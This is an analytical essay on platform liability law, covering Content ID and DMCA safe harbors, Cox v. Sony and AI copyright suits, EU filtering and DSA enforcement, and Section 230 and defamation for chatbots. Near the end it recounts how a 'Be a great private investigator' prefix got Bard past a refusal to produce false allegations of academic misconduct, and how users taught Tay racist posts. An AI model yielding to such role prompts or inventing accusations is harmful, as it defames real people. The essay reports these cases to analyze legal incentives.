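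The statute's conditions explain why YouTube has a takedown desk, but not why it built Content ID. That decision had more to do with uncertainty about whether meeting the conditions would be enough, and with a business deal that needed the same technology. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

### How the matching works

A copyright owner supplies a reference file, such as a recording. A typical audio system measures which frequencies are loud at each moment and stores the most distinctive features as a compact "fingerprint". It does the same with every new upload, then searches for a stretch where the features and their timing match. This method can find a song in a compressed or noisy copy, which comparing the files directly would miss. When Content ID finds a match, it blocks the video, leaves it up and gives the owner the advertising revenue, or tracks its audience, depending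 on what the owner has chosen.

Some uploaders alter the pitch or mirror the picture to avoid a match. YouTube acknowledges that looser matching catches more disguised copies but also flags works that are only similar. Even a perfect match doesn't establish infringement, because the software can detect 20 seconds of a song in a video but not whether the uploader has a license or is making fair use of the song, which under American law can include uses such as criticism and parody.

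Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14% more than in the previous year, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which draws on YouTube's latest transparency report. These claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube and came from only 4,454 copyright owners. The owners chose to take the revenue in over 90% of cases. Content ID had paid owners more than $12 billion by the end of 2024. Software makes nearly all the claims. People made only 0.37% of them in the second half of 2023, for which YouTube gives a breakdown.

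Uploaders disputed 0.51% of the 2025 claims and won 67% of the disputes, or about 8.7 million claims. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, a dispute counts in the uploader's favor if the owner releases the claim or fails to respond within 30 days. Uploaders may therefore have won some disputes because owners with valid claims did not pursue them.

Two posts on the Kluwer Copyright Blog drew opposite conclusions from YouTube's transparency data. *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* took the 3.7 million disputes in the first half of 2021 as proof that over-blocking is real. *YouTube’s Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)* found that later data did not substantiate the concern, although it accepted that some removals were unjustified. The figures can't establish an error rate because they leave out uploaders who had a good defense but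 never used it. They do show that even a tiny percentage of mistakes amounts to millions of videos a year. In most cases, though, the video stays up and the uploader loses advertising revenue, which is milder than a takedown.

Cost limits how far other companies can copy the system. YouTube says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools. In a white paper opposing proposals to make filters compulsory, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that no competitor could afford to build such a filter and pay copyright owners as YouTube does. European law has since moved some way toward requiring large platforms to use filters.

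### How often notices are wrong

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, is the best-known study of ordinary takedown notices. They interviewed or surveyed about three dozen online services and copyright owners, and found that most services still received few notices and checked them by hand. A small number received automated notices in bulk, and some of those had voluntarily added filters. Several services said they removed material when in doubt because the possible damages were so high, and users rarely sent counter-notices.

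For the main quantitative part, the researchers randomly sampled 1,826 of the more than 108 million takedown requests that companies, chiefly Google, had given to a public archive over six months in 2013. They compared each request with the work it named and, where possible, with the material it targeted. In 4.2% of the requests, the work and the material plainly did not match, as when a notice about one singer pointed to a page about another. At that rate, the full set would contain about 4.5 million such requests. Another 28.4% raised some question about their validity, for example because they described the work vaguely or targeted a possible fair use.

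The 4.2% figure is solid, but the larger one is easy to misread, because a questionable notice is not necessarily wrong. A notice with a defective description may still target a pirated film. Nearly all the requests concerned links in Google Search, where automated systems send most of the notices. In a separate sample from Google's image search, where individuals sent more of the requests, about 70% were questionable, a much higher share. However, more than half came from one person, and without her requests the figure was about 37%.

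Later work has mostly focused on YouTube. Gray and Suzor (2020) used machine learning to study how its mix of automated and human decisions affected different types of video. Their method shows which videos were subject to enforcement but not whether that enforcement was lawful. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested Content ID more directly by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. They judged the matching technology advanced but criticized the institutional arrangements around it.

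Restricting who can use a removal tool seems to reduce abuse. TorrentFreak reports that in 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of requests through its public takedown form to be probably false claims of ownership. The rate of attempted abuse was more than ten times higher on the form than across YouTube's other removal tools. But restricting access also means an independent musician may have to rely on the form while a record label can use the filter.

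### *Cox v. Sony*

Everything so far assumes that a service without the safe harbor would face a serious risk of liability. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court removed much of that risk for one important kind of claim, contributory infringement. A person who copies a work without permission is a direct infringer. Courts can also hold someone else responsible for helping, which is called secondary liability, and contributory infringement is one form of it. Before 2026, lower courts had generally allowed contributory infringement claims against anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

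Sony and other music companies sent Cox Communications, an ISP, notices identifying connections that its customers were using to share songs illegally. Cox's policy allowed permanent disconnection only after 13 notices, and over two years it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony* (2026). In one email, an employee predicted that a customer would infringe again but gave him another chance, noting that he paid $317.63 a month. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified.

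Cox could not use the safe harbor. In an earlier case, an appeals court had found that Cox routinely reconnected customers it had terminated. Stanford CIS (2018) drew the lesson that a provider can't altogether fail to implement its own policy. A jury then ordered Cox to pay $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 a work.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding of contributory infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service is liable only if it intended its customers to infringe, and that continuing to serve particular customers it knows are infringing is not enough to prove intent. A plaintiff can prove intent in only two ways. The first is inducement, where the company actively encouraged infringement, as in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which a file-sharing company had advertised its software to people looking for free music. The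 second is to show that the service is tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Videocassette recorders did not fit that description in 1984 because people also used them to watch television programs later. Neither applied to Cox, because it had not encouraged infringement and internet access has many lawful uses.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's rule. She would have kept other traditional grounds for liability, above all aiding and abetting, which can apply when someone knows that their help will almost certainly be used for a wrong. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) explains that Cox was not liable even under that approach because it knew which connection someone had used to infringe, but not which of the people sharing it had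 done so. Sotomayor warned that the majority's rule would let an ISP knowingly connect a website that hosts only pirated material without being liable.

### Are the conditions still worth meeting?

Sotomayor also objected that the ruling leaves ISPs little reason to meet the safe harbor's conditions. Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would do nothing under this rule, the National Law Review reports. The majority answered that section 512 creates defenses and does not impose liability, so a company does not infringe copyright merely by ignoring its conditions. That reading of the statute is correct, but it doesn't address her point about incentives. Mass Law Blog raises the same concern about the entire notice-and-takedown system, not just the rules on repeat infringers.

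Lawyers for the industry advise companies to keep complying. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Reverses Fourth Circuit in $1 Billion Copyright Case* warns that stopping could support other theories of liability and provoke Congress. The first point has some force. Cox won partly because, according to the majority, it had repeatedly discouraged infringement. Days after the decision, a federal court in California let a photographer sue Twitter, now X, for allegedly ignoring more than 100 notices about his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) interprets this ruling as a sign that ignoring specific notices remains dangerous. That may be right, but the ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge is not enough, and it came before either side had presented evidence.

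The reply is more convincing for hosts than for ISPs. *Cox* did not change vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. Cox itself avoided that liability because its customers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. A host that sells advertising beside a video, and can delete the video, is more exposed, and answering notices costs less than a trial. YouTube also has good reason to keep Content ID, which brings in licensed music and revenue. An ISP that terminates a household's service loses a monthly payment and now gains very little legal protection, so the repeat-infringer policy is the condition most likely to weaken.

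The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could restore the incentive by broadening secondary liability or by making some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory. Members of both chambers have instead introduced bills that would let courts order ISPs to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. Such an order would impose a control directly, whether or not the ISP wants the safe harbor's protection.

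### AI tools whose users infringe

Section 512 has never fit generative AI well. Its protection for hosts covers material stored at a user's direction, which probably doesn't include an image that a model has just generated. *Cox* matters more to developers because a general-purpose chatbot or image generator has many lawful uses, and under the new rule, knowing that some users infringe does not make a developer liable for their infringement.

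The effect on lawsuits was quick. In August 2026, the federal judge handling the New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft dismissed the news publishers' claims that the companies had materially contributed to infringement by users, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The publishers had already agreed to drop the claims and cannot bring them again. Another group of newspapers had dropped its contributory claims in July, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World expected most such claims to be dropped too, in *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026).

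Plaintiffs have done better when they target part of a product rather than the whole. Authors suing the chipmaker NVIDIA allege that its toolkit for building language models included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service, but the judge considered only the scripts and held in May 2026 that they might plausibly have no lawful use, Frankfurt Kurnit reports. If that approach lasts, a developer could reduce its risk by deleting one component without changing the rest of the product.

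Advertising is the other weak point. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the makers of two generators that can produce their characters. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that a California judge let both direct and secondary claims proceed against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Hailuo AI. Midjourney, an American company, has asked for judgment, arguing that the studios cannot show it clearly encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' answer that *Cox* does not rule out claims of intentional promotion.

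A filter can still help a developer in a dispute about intent. In *Grokster*, the Court treated the companies' failure to develop filters as further evidence that they wanted users to infringe, but said this failure would not have been enough by itself. So a developer whose advertising features famous characters has a reason to block requests for them. A developer that advertises carefully has little reason to filter outputs or retrain its model on account of its users' infringements, even after a complaint. Developers face stronger legal pressure from direct liability for what the model itself reproduces, which *Cox* did not change.

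## European platform law: required filtering, deadlines and risk assessments

American law has separate protections for copyright and for most other claims against platforms. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000, created a single hosting exemption for nearly all claims, whether they concern a pirated film, a defamatory post or an advertisement for counterfeit shoes. A service that stores what its users provide is not liable for an unlawful item it does not know about, provided it removes the item promptly after finding out. In a suit for damages, the host can also lose the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

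The directive also bars member states from imposing a general obligation to monitor, so they can't require a host to search everything its users post. Courts can still order a host to look for something specific. In a 2019 case about insults to an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove identical and nearly identical copies of an unlawful post, as long as software could find them without Facebook having to make a new judgment about each one.

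These rules give hosts a reason to set up a process for handling complaints, much as section 512 does in the United States. They originally left it unclear whether a host that voluntarily searched for illegal material could keep its exemption. In a 2011 case against eBay, the Court of Justice held that a host loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the items or control over them, and companies worried that searching might count as such a role. Since then, European lawmakers have added filtering duties for copyright, deadlines for acting on hate speech and risk assessments for the largest services.

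### Copyright: filters without the word "filter"

Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive removed the hosting exemption for copyright claims against large services that share their users' uploads, such as YouTube. These services are now directly liable when a user uploads a protected work without permission. To escape liability, a service must show that it made "best efforts" to get a license and to keep works off the site when their owners had supplied the necessary information. It must also remove a work promptly after a notice and try to prevent it from being uploaded again.

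The directive doesn't mention upload filters, but a large service can keep a song off its site only by checking every new upload, which takes software like Content ID. Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the key provisions, arguing that they threatened freedom of expression. In its *Judgment in Case C-401/19* (2022), the Court agreed that services must in effect review uploads in advance and that many need automatic tools to do so. *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) points out that the Court also noted that no valid alternative to such tools seems to exist at present.

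The Court nevertheless upheld Article 17, because the directive limits what a service may block:

- A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads is incompatible with freedom of expression.
- Users must be able to upload parodies, pastiches and other permitted uses, and services must tell them so.
- A service is liable for failing to block a work only if the owner supplied the relevant information.
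- A service does not have to block an upload if it would need to make its own legal assessment to know that the upload was unlawful.
- Users must have a way to challenge wrongful blocking.

Because matching software can't recognize parody, Germany's implementing law uses length as a rough test instead. If an upload uses less than half of a work, combines it with other material and takes only a small amount, such as up to 15 seconds of a film or song, the service generally has to leave it up until the owner complains. The filter blocks the obvious copies, and notice and takedown handles the doubtful ones. This makes a user who quotes a few seconds for a joke much less likely to be blocked, though a pirate can exploit the threshold by posting short clips.

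Article 17 also has lighter rules for young companies with little revenue, which partly addresses the objection that only a company as rich as YouTube can afford a filter. YouTube had already been running its Content ID filter for more than a decade, so the main change for YouTube was that the filter became part of its legal defense in Europe, which it has never been under section 512. Article 17 covers works that users upload, so it does not extend to what a chatbot generates.

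### Hate speech: the 24-hour deadline

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, instead required large social networks to respond quickly to complaints. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) explains that networks had to delete "obviously unlawful content" within 24 hours and that those with more than 100 complaints a year had to publish reports twice a year. The deadline for less obvious cases was generally seven days, and fines could reach €50 million, according to Digiday's *‘Before, it was a black box’*. The act did not require networks to filter uploads and did not address re-uploads, so a network that had deleted a video could wait for a new complaint before removing the same video again.

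#### Did it cause over-blocking?

Many critics expected Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) to cause over-blocking, as Wu's account of intermediaries would predict, but the networks' first reports did not show indiscriminate deletion. Twitter received 264,000 complaints in the first half of 2018 and removed or blocked about 11% of the reported content. The Berlin research institute HIIG noted that all the platforms had rejected a large majority of complaints, and that people still disagreed about whether over-blocking had occurred.

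A low removal rate can still include many mistakes, depending on how many complaints were justified. If only 5% of complaints to Twitter were justified, more than half of its removals were mistakes. The German government evaluated the act in 2020 and said it lacked the data to judge the quality of the platforms' decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*.

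The reports are also incomplete because companies usually checked a complaint against their own worldwide rules first, and turned to German criminal law only if the post broke none of them. Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* argues that relying on their own standards let companies avoid the risk of severe liability under the act. A company could respond to NetzDG by tightening its own rules, and the extra deletions would not appear in the reports as removals under German law.

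The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) collected comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, 20 in each country, and had legal experts classify the ones that were later deleted. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the country and platform. This is strong evidence that platforms and page owners delete a lot of lawful speech, but much weaker evidence about the effect of NetzDG, since only Germany had the act and the shares were high in all three countries. Some of the deleted comments were spam, and a page owner may remove a rude comment for reasons unrelated to the law.

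There was under-blocking too. In February 2020 the Counter Extremism Project reported to YouTube videos that it considered plainly illegal, and YouTube removed only 35% of them. In some cases YouTube blocked one copy of a video and left an identical copy up.

Authorities aimed the fines at systematic failures in handling complaints, so a wrong decision about one post carried little risk, which may explain why platforms did not delete everything. In 2019 Germany fined Facebook €2 million for publishing incomplete figures about the complaints it had received.

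#### Effects on posts and on hate crime

In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) examined whether the act reduced harm. They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for refugee. Google's Perspective software scored each tweet from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly the share of people who would find it rude or disrespectful. The researchers then compared users likely to be affected by the act with other users, before and after it took effect in late 2017.

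Toxicity fell by 19% of the average, relative to other users, among the quarter of users whose earlier tweets had been most toxic. It fell by about 5% among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The smaller figure is more trustworthy because people chosen for unusually high scores in one period tend to score lower in the next even if nothing else changes, and choosing users by party avoids most of this problem. The data contain only tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them, so the drop reflects both deleted tweets and tweets that people decided not to write.

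To measure hate crime, the researchers used a record of 10,080 attacks and other incidents against refugees. They expected the act to matter more where more people had been seeing far-right posts, so they compared German municipalities by the number of AfD Facebook followers per inhabitant. After the act, a municipality one standard deviation higher on this measure had about 1% fewer incidents than would otherwise be expected. The decline was twice as large for attacks by groups as for those by individuals, and surveys found no improvement in attitudes toward refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the act probably made attacks harder to coordinate without changing people's attitudes.

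Attacks on refugees were already well below their 2016 peak when the act passed, which makes a small effect hard to isolate. The researchers address this by showing that attacks had followed similar trends in municipalities with many and few AfD followers before the act. They also compared Germany with a weighted combination of 21 other countries and estimated that the act prevented about 250 violent hate crimes a year. That estimate is less reliable because countries count hate crimes in very different ways.

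Even so, the study is unusually good evidence that a duty to act after complaints can prevent injuries outside the platform. It did not measure the harm to lawful speech. In a later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept that deleting posts may distort debate and suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead.

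### The Digital Services Act: risk assessment and design

Germany repealed most of NetzDG in 2024, when the Digital Services Act (DSA) took over. The DSA, an EU regulation that applies directly in every member state, keeps the hosting exemption and the ban on general monitoring. Article 7 adds that a service does not lose the exemption merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith. Congress gave American platforms similar reassurance after *Stratton Oakmont*, but the European version is weaker because a host that finds an unlawful item must still remove it to stay protected. Searching by hand therefore carries more risk than automatic blocking, as it does under section 512.

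The larger change is in Articles 34 and 35, which apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect, such a service must assess the "systemic risks" it creates. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental health and elections. It must then take reasonable measures to reduce these risks, such as redesigning a feature, changing an algorithm or moderating differently. Independent auditors check the work, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

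The hosting exemption does not depend on any of this. A platform with a poor risk assessment can be fined, but it is still not liable for a post it didn't know about, and even an excellent assessment earns it no additional immunity. The incentive to redesign a product therefore comes mainly from the regulator's fines, and it applies even where no individual could prove that the design injured them.

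#### What the Commission has enforced

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X for three breaches. One was X's design choice to sell the blue checkmark that had once marked verified accounts, which exposed users to impersonation scams, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The other two concerned transparency.

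The Commission then fined two shopping sites in 2026. In May it fined Temu €200 million because the company's risk assessment relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about Temu itself (Kurzy.cz, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*). In July it fined AliExpress €550 million for assessing its risks badly and failing to reduce them (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In the AliExpress case, the Commission examined staffing, the effectiveness of detection systems, and the design of the recommendation and advertising systems (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026). AliExpress called the decision disproportionate (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026).

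Cases about addictive design go further into how a product works. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neglected the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalized feed. It considered the app's screen-time tools too easy to ignore and said TikTok needed to change the "basic design" of the service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks at night (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) describes this as the first enforcement action directed at a platform's harmful architecture.

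In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026). In November it added a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed can draw vulnerable users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

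Preliminary findings are accusations, which the companies can contest before the Commission decides. They already give engineers more guidance than the *K.G.M.* verdict did, because they identify the features the Commission considers at fault. But the process is slow. The Commission fined Temu two years after first placing the site under these rules.

#### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Only Google Search and Bing had previously been designated as very large online search engines (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

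The right category for ChatGPT was not obvious, and *Between Search and Platform* (2026) had examined the question months earlier. A DSA platform spreads its users' posts to the public, which ChatGPT mostly does not do. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer prompts by searching the web. That leaves some doubt about answers the model writes without searching. The Commission says its powers extend to the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system", which is broad enough to support an investigation of the model itself.

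The designation imposes more duties but provides no additional protection from liability. The hosting exemption covers information that a user provides, so it probably does not cover text that the model writes.

This DSA rule suits training-time controls better than the other European rules so far. If OpenAI found that ChatGPT encourages some teenagers to eat dangerously little, it could retrain the model, add an output filter or change the product for minors. The DSA would require only that the chosen measures be reasonable and effective. A regulator that can demand internal test results is also better placed than most judges to see whether the training worked. But OpenAI has until about the end of 2026 to comply, so it is not yet clear which measures it will choose or which ones the Commission will accept.

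The DSA can also regulate an AI system through the platform that contains it. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into X's chatbot, Grok. People injured by an AI product will often have to seek compensation under other laws, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software.

### *Russmedia*: checks before publication

In August 2018, someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site falsely stating that a woman was offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

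Russmedia had met the conditions of the hosting exemption, and a Romanian appeals court accepted that defense. But the woman also relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) requires a marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, before it publishes them. The marketplace must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and generally refuse the advertisement if neither is true. It must also try to stop other sites from copying sensitive advertisements.

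Only a check before publication could have protected this woman, because the advertisement spread within an hour. But the ruling means a marketplace has to screen every advertisement to find the sensitive ones, and identify people who might have good reasons to stay anonymous. A small site may find it cheaper to reject anything about health or sexuality. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the ban on general monitoring, and Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes it as a departure from long-standing case law.

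Woods (2025) notes that it is disputed how far the Russmedia ruling extends beyond marketplaces. The Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, which let the company copy and redistribute advertisements for its own purposes. Many social networks have similar terms, but checking the identity of everyone mentioned in billions of posts would be a far larger task. The DSA's version of the exemption is unlikely to change the result. In *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026), Heuking treats it as the same exemption in a newer law and expects more pressure on platforms to prevent violations in advance. A host in Europe can therefore be liable for publishing an item that contains sensitive personal data, even if it answers every complaint on time.

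## Chatbots and false statements about people: what Section 230 and defamation law reward

The woman in *Russmedia* could blame an anonymous advertiser as well as the website. When a chatbot falsely calls someone a murderer, there may be no other person to blame, because nobody wrote the sentence before the model generated it, so the victim's obvious target is the developer. In the United States, Section 230 determines whether the developer is immune. If the developer is not immune, the victim must prove defamation, which means a false statement of fact, communicated to at least one other person, that harms the victim's reputation.

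### Is a chatbot's answer somebody else's information?

Section 230 covers only "information provided by another information content provider". Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. A developer therefore has no immunity for an answer it partly created.

In March 2023 Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She wrote that ChatGPT works with material other people supply, namely the web pages in its training data and the user's request. Courts had already protected Google for extracting snippets from websites and autocompleting search queries, and she saw ChatGPT's answers as the same sort of process. When a reader asked about conclusions that appear nowhere in the training data,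 she replied that the better argument was the prompt, because the user is the original creator. She also feared that without immunity, people could elicit an unlawful answer from a chatbot and then sue over it, and that small developers could not cope with the lawsuits.

Chris Cox, a co-author of Section 230, said in 2023 that the statute will not be a defense when ChatGPT creates the content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, reached the same conclusion but did not welcome it, because he expected companies without immunity to limit what their models could do and to censor lawful speech.

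Courts usually settle such questions with the material-contribution test. A service becomes a co-creator if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it merely organizes or displays the content. Roommates.com lost its immunity for the questions it forced users to answer, but kept it for an open comment box. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Yelp did not become the author of its users' reviews by turning them into a star rating.

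Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a neighbor, giving only his name, and the chatbot answers that the neighbor once robbed a bank. The model supplied the accusation that makes the answer unlawful. If the user had instead asked the chatbot to fix the spelling in a letter accusing the neighbor, the accusation would have come from the user, and the developer would have a good claim to immunity.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written extensively on AI and libel, objects that immunity would leave the neighbor with nobody to sue, since the user only asked a question. His Hoover Institution discussion *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) covers why Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

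Miers has since changed her mind. She told Reason that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partial creators, and that AI will eventually need its own kind of immunity. Her earlier comparison with search snippets still partly holds when a chatbot accurately repeats what a website says, but it fails when the chatbot invents an accusation, because a snippet shows text from an existing website.

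### Advertisements that Meta's software wrote

In March 2026, a federal court in California took a similar view of AI-written advertisements in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Meta's generative tools to help create fraudulent investment ads. The court held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if its tools had generated the text and images. It imagined a scammer who asks for an ad promising astronomical weekly returns and receives several versions, some with new lines about escaping a paycheck-to-paycheck life. The court reasoned that Meta alone would have come up with those lines.

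Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, call the ruling unprecedented because it treats Meta as a possible creator of the ads and not just as a contributor to them. A company that helps someone else commit fraud is usually liable only if it knew about the fraud, but federal false advertising law does not require intent from a company that makes a false claim itself. The material-contribution test determines only whether a company is immune, so the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. The court also assumed that the allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, and other courts need not follow its ruling.

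Platforms have generally kept their immunity for tools that suggest keywords or choose an audience. *Bouck* therefore makes it legally safer for a platform to rearrange an advertiser's own words than to write new ones. If Meta wants to keep writing new ad text, it has a reason to add an output filter that blocks promises of guaranteed returns.

### Four designs and their immunity

Before there were any rulings on these questions, *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argued that immunity depends on how a system produces its answers, and compared four designs.

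| Design | How it produces an answer | Likely protection under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | Continues the text with likely words | Little, except where it repeats its training data or the user's own text |
| Quotes-only system | Copies passages from existing sources | Strong, unless the selection changes the meaning |
| Retrieval system | Finds documents, then writes an answer from them | Strong for quotations, doubtful for whatever the model adds |
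| Model tuned on human feedback | Writes an answer in line with examples and ratings that the company paid for | Doubtful, though ratings from ordinary users may count as information from others |

A raw pretrained model rarely declines to answer, because an answer is the most likely text to follow a question. If a user asks what a scholar of intellectual property "was accused of", the most likely continuation is an accusation about intellectual property. Something like this happened when an older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley, who has written about trade secrets, had been found liable for misappropriating them.

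The quotes-only system avoids this because every sentence has a human author whom a victim can sue. A federal appeals court protected Google's search snippets on similar grounds in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). But quotations can still mislead. Google once answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a website's list of things *not* to do. Courts might refuse immunity in a case like that because the selection itself created the danger.

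Retrieval only partly ties a chatbot's answer to its sources. The system searches for relevant pages and puts them in the prompt for the model to draw on, but the model can still add claims that none of the pages contain. A 2023 test of search engines that worked this way found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. A citation can even make an invented claim more dangerous by giving it an apparent source.

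The design with the best legal protection may therefore be worse for users. A quotes-only system could reproduce a web page that encourages suicide and remain immune, while a company that trained its model to avoid such material might not be. Henderson and colleagues find this ironic, because Congress wrote Section 230 to stop the law from punishing services for moderating.

### How safer training can weaken a defense

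When a company pays people to write sample answers for fine-tuning, those answers are its own speech, so the more it uses, the harder it is to argue that its model only passes on information from others. The company could rely on its users' ratings instead, but users can corrupt a model. In 2016, users quickly taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist posts.

Tuning probably reduces immunity only modestly for an ordinary chatbot, because a raw model that invents accusations had little immunity to begin with. The loss is more serious for a company that could otherwise have offered a quotes-only or retrieval system.

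The effect on what a company can be said to have known matters more. In American law, a public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence. To find actual malice, courts generally look for knowledge about the particular statement, much as they look for knowledge of particular infringing clips under the copyright safe harbor.

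Suppose a tester finds a chatbot calling a senator a thief. The developer records the problem and trains the model to stop. The training works for most questions, but the model still makes the accusation when a user phrases the request differently. The senator's lawyers now have a document proving that the developer knew the claim was false, which they would not have if the developer had never tested the model. Such incomplete fixes are realistic. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard declined to say what Peter Henderson had been accused of, but when the request began with "Be a great private investigator", it generated detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct.

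Negligence law, by contrast, encourages testing and tuning, because they are evidence of reasonable care toward a private person. As in copyright, deliberate ignorance can also count as knowledge. So the incentive to avoid learning about false statements is strongest for claims by public figures, whose names also come up most often.

A badly chosen rule could also make models less informative. Software can judge whether a sentence is positive or negative with over 97% accuracy on a popular test, but automatic fact-checking remains much harder. Henderson and colleagues warn that a developer afraid of defamation suits might therefore train its model to say only nice things about people, or nothing at all. Such a model could not explain a dictator's crimes to a student, and it might withhold true information about a sexual predator.

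### A safe harbor for standard practices

Their remedy is to stop asking what the company or its software knew. A developer would be liable for a false statement only if it had not designed its system with the standard practices for reducing that risk. Developers that followed the practices would have a safe harbor. Henderson and colleagues suggest four kinds:

- technical choices that suit the product, so that a search engine would not use a purely generative model to report what is on the web;
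- human feedback during training, which the law would encourage;
- a notice-and-takedown process for errors that persist after a complaint;
- restrictions, labels or special methods for sensitive subjects such as medical advice.

As an interim measure, they read Section 230(c)(2), which protects good-faith moderation, to mean that trying to remove false statements should not increase a developer's liability. That reading fits the provision's purpose, but the text concerns restricting access to material, so a court might not apply it to a model that writes new answers based on text the company commissioned.

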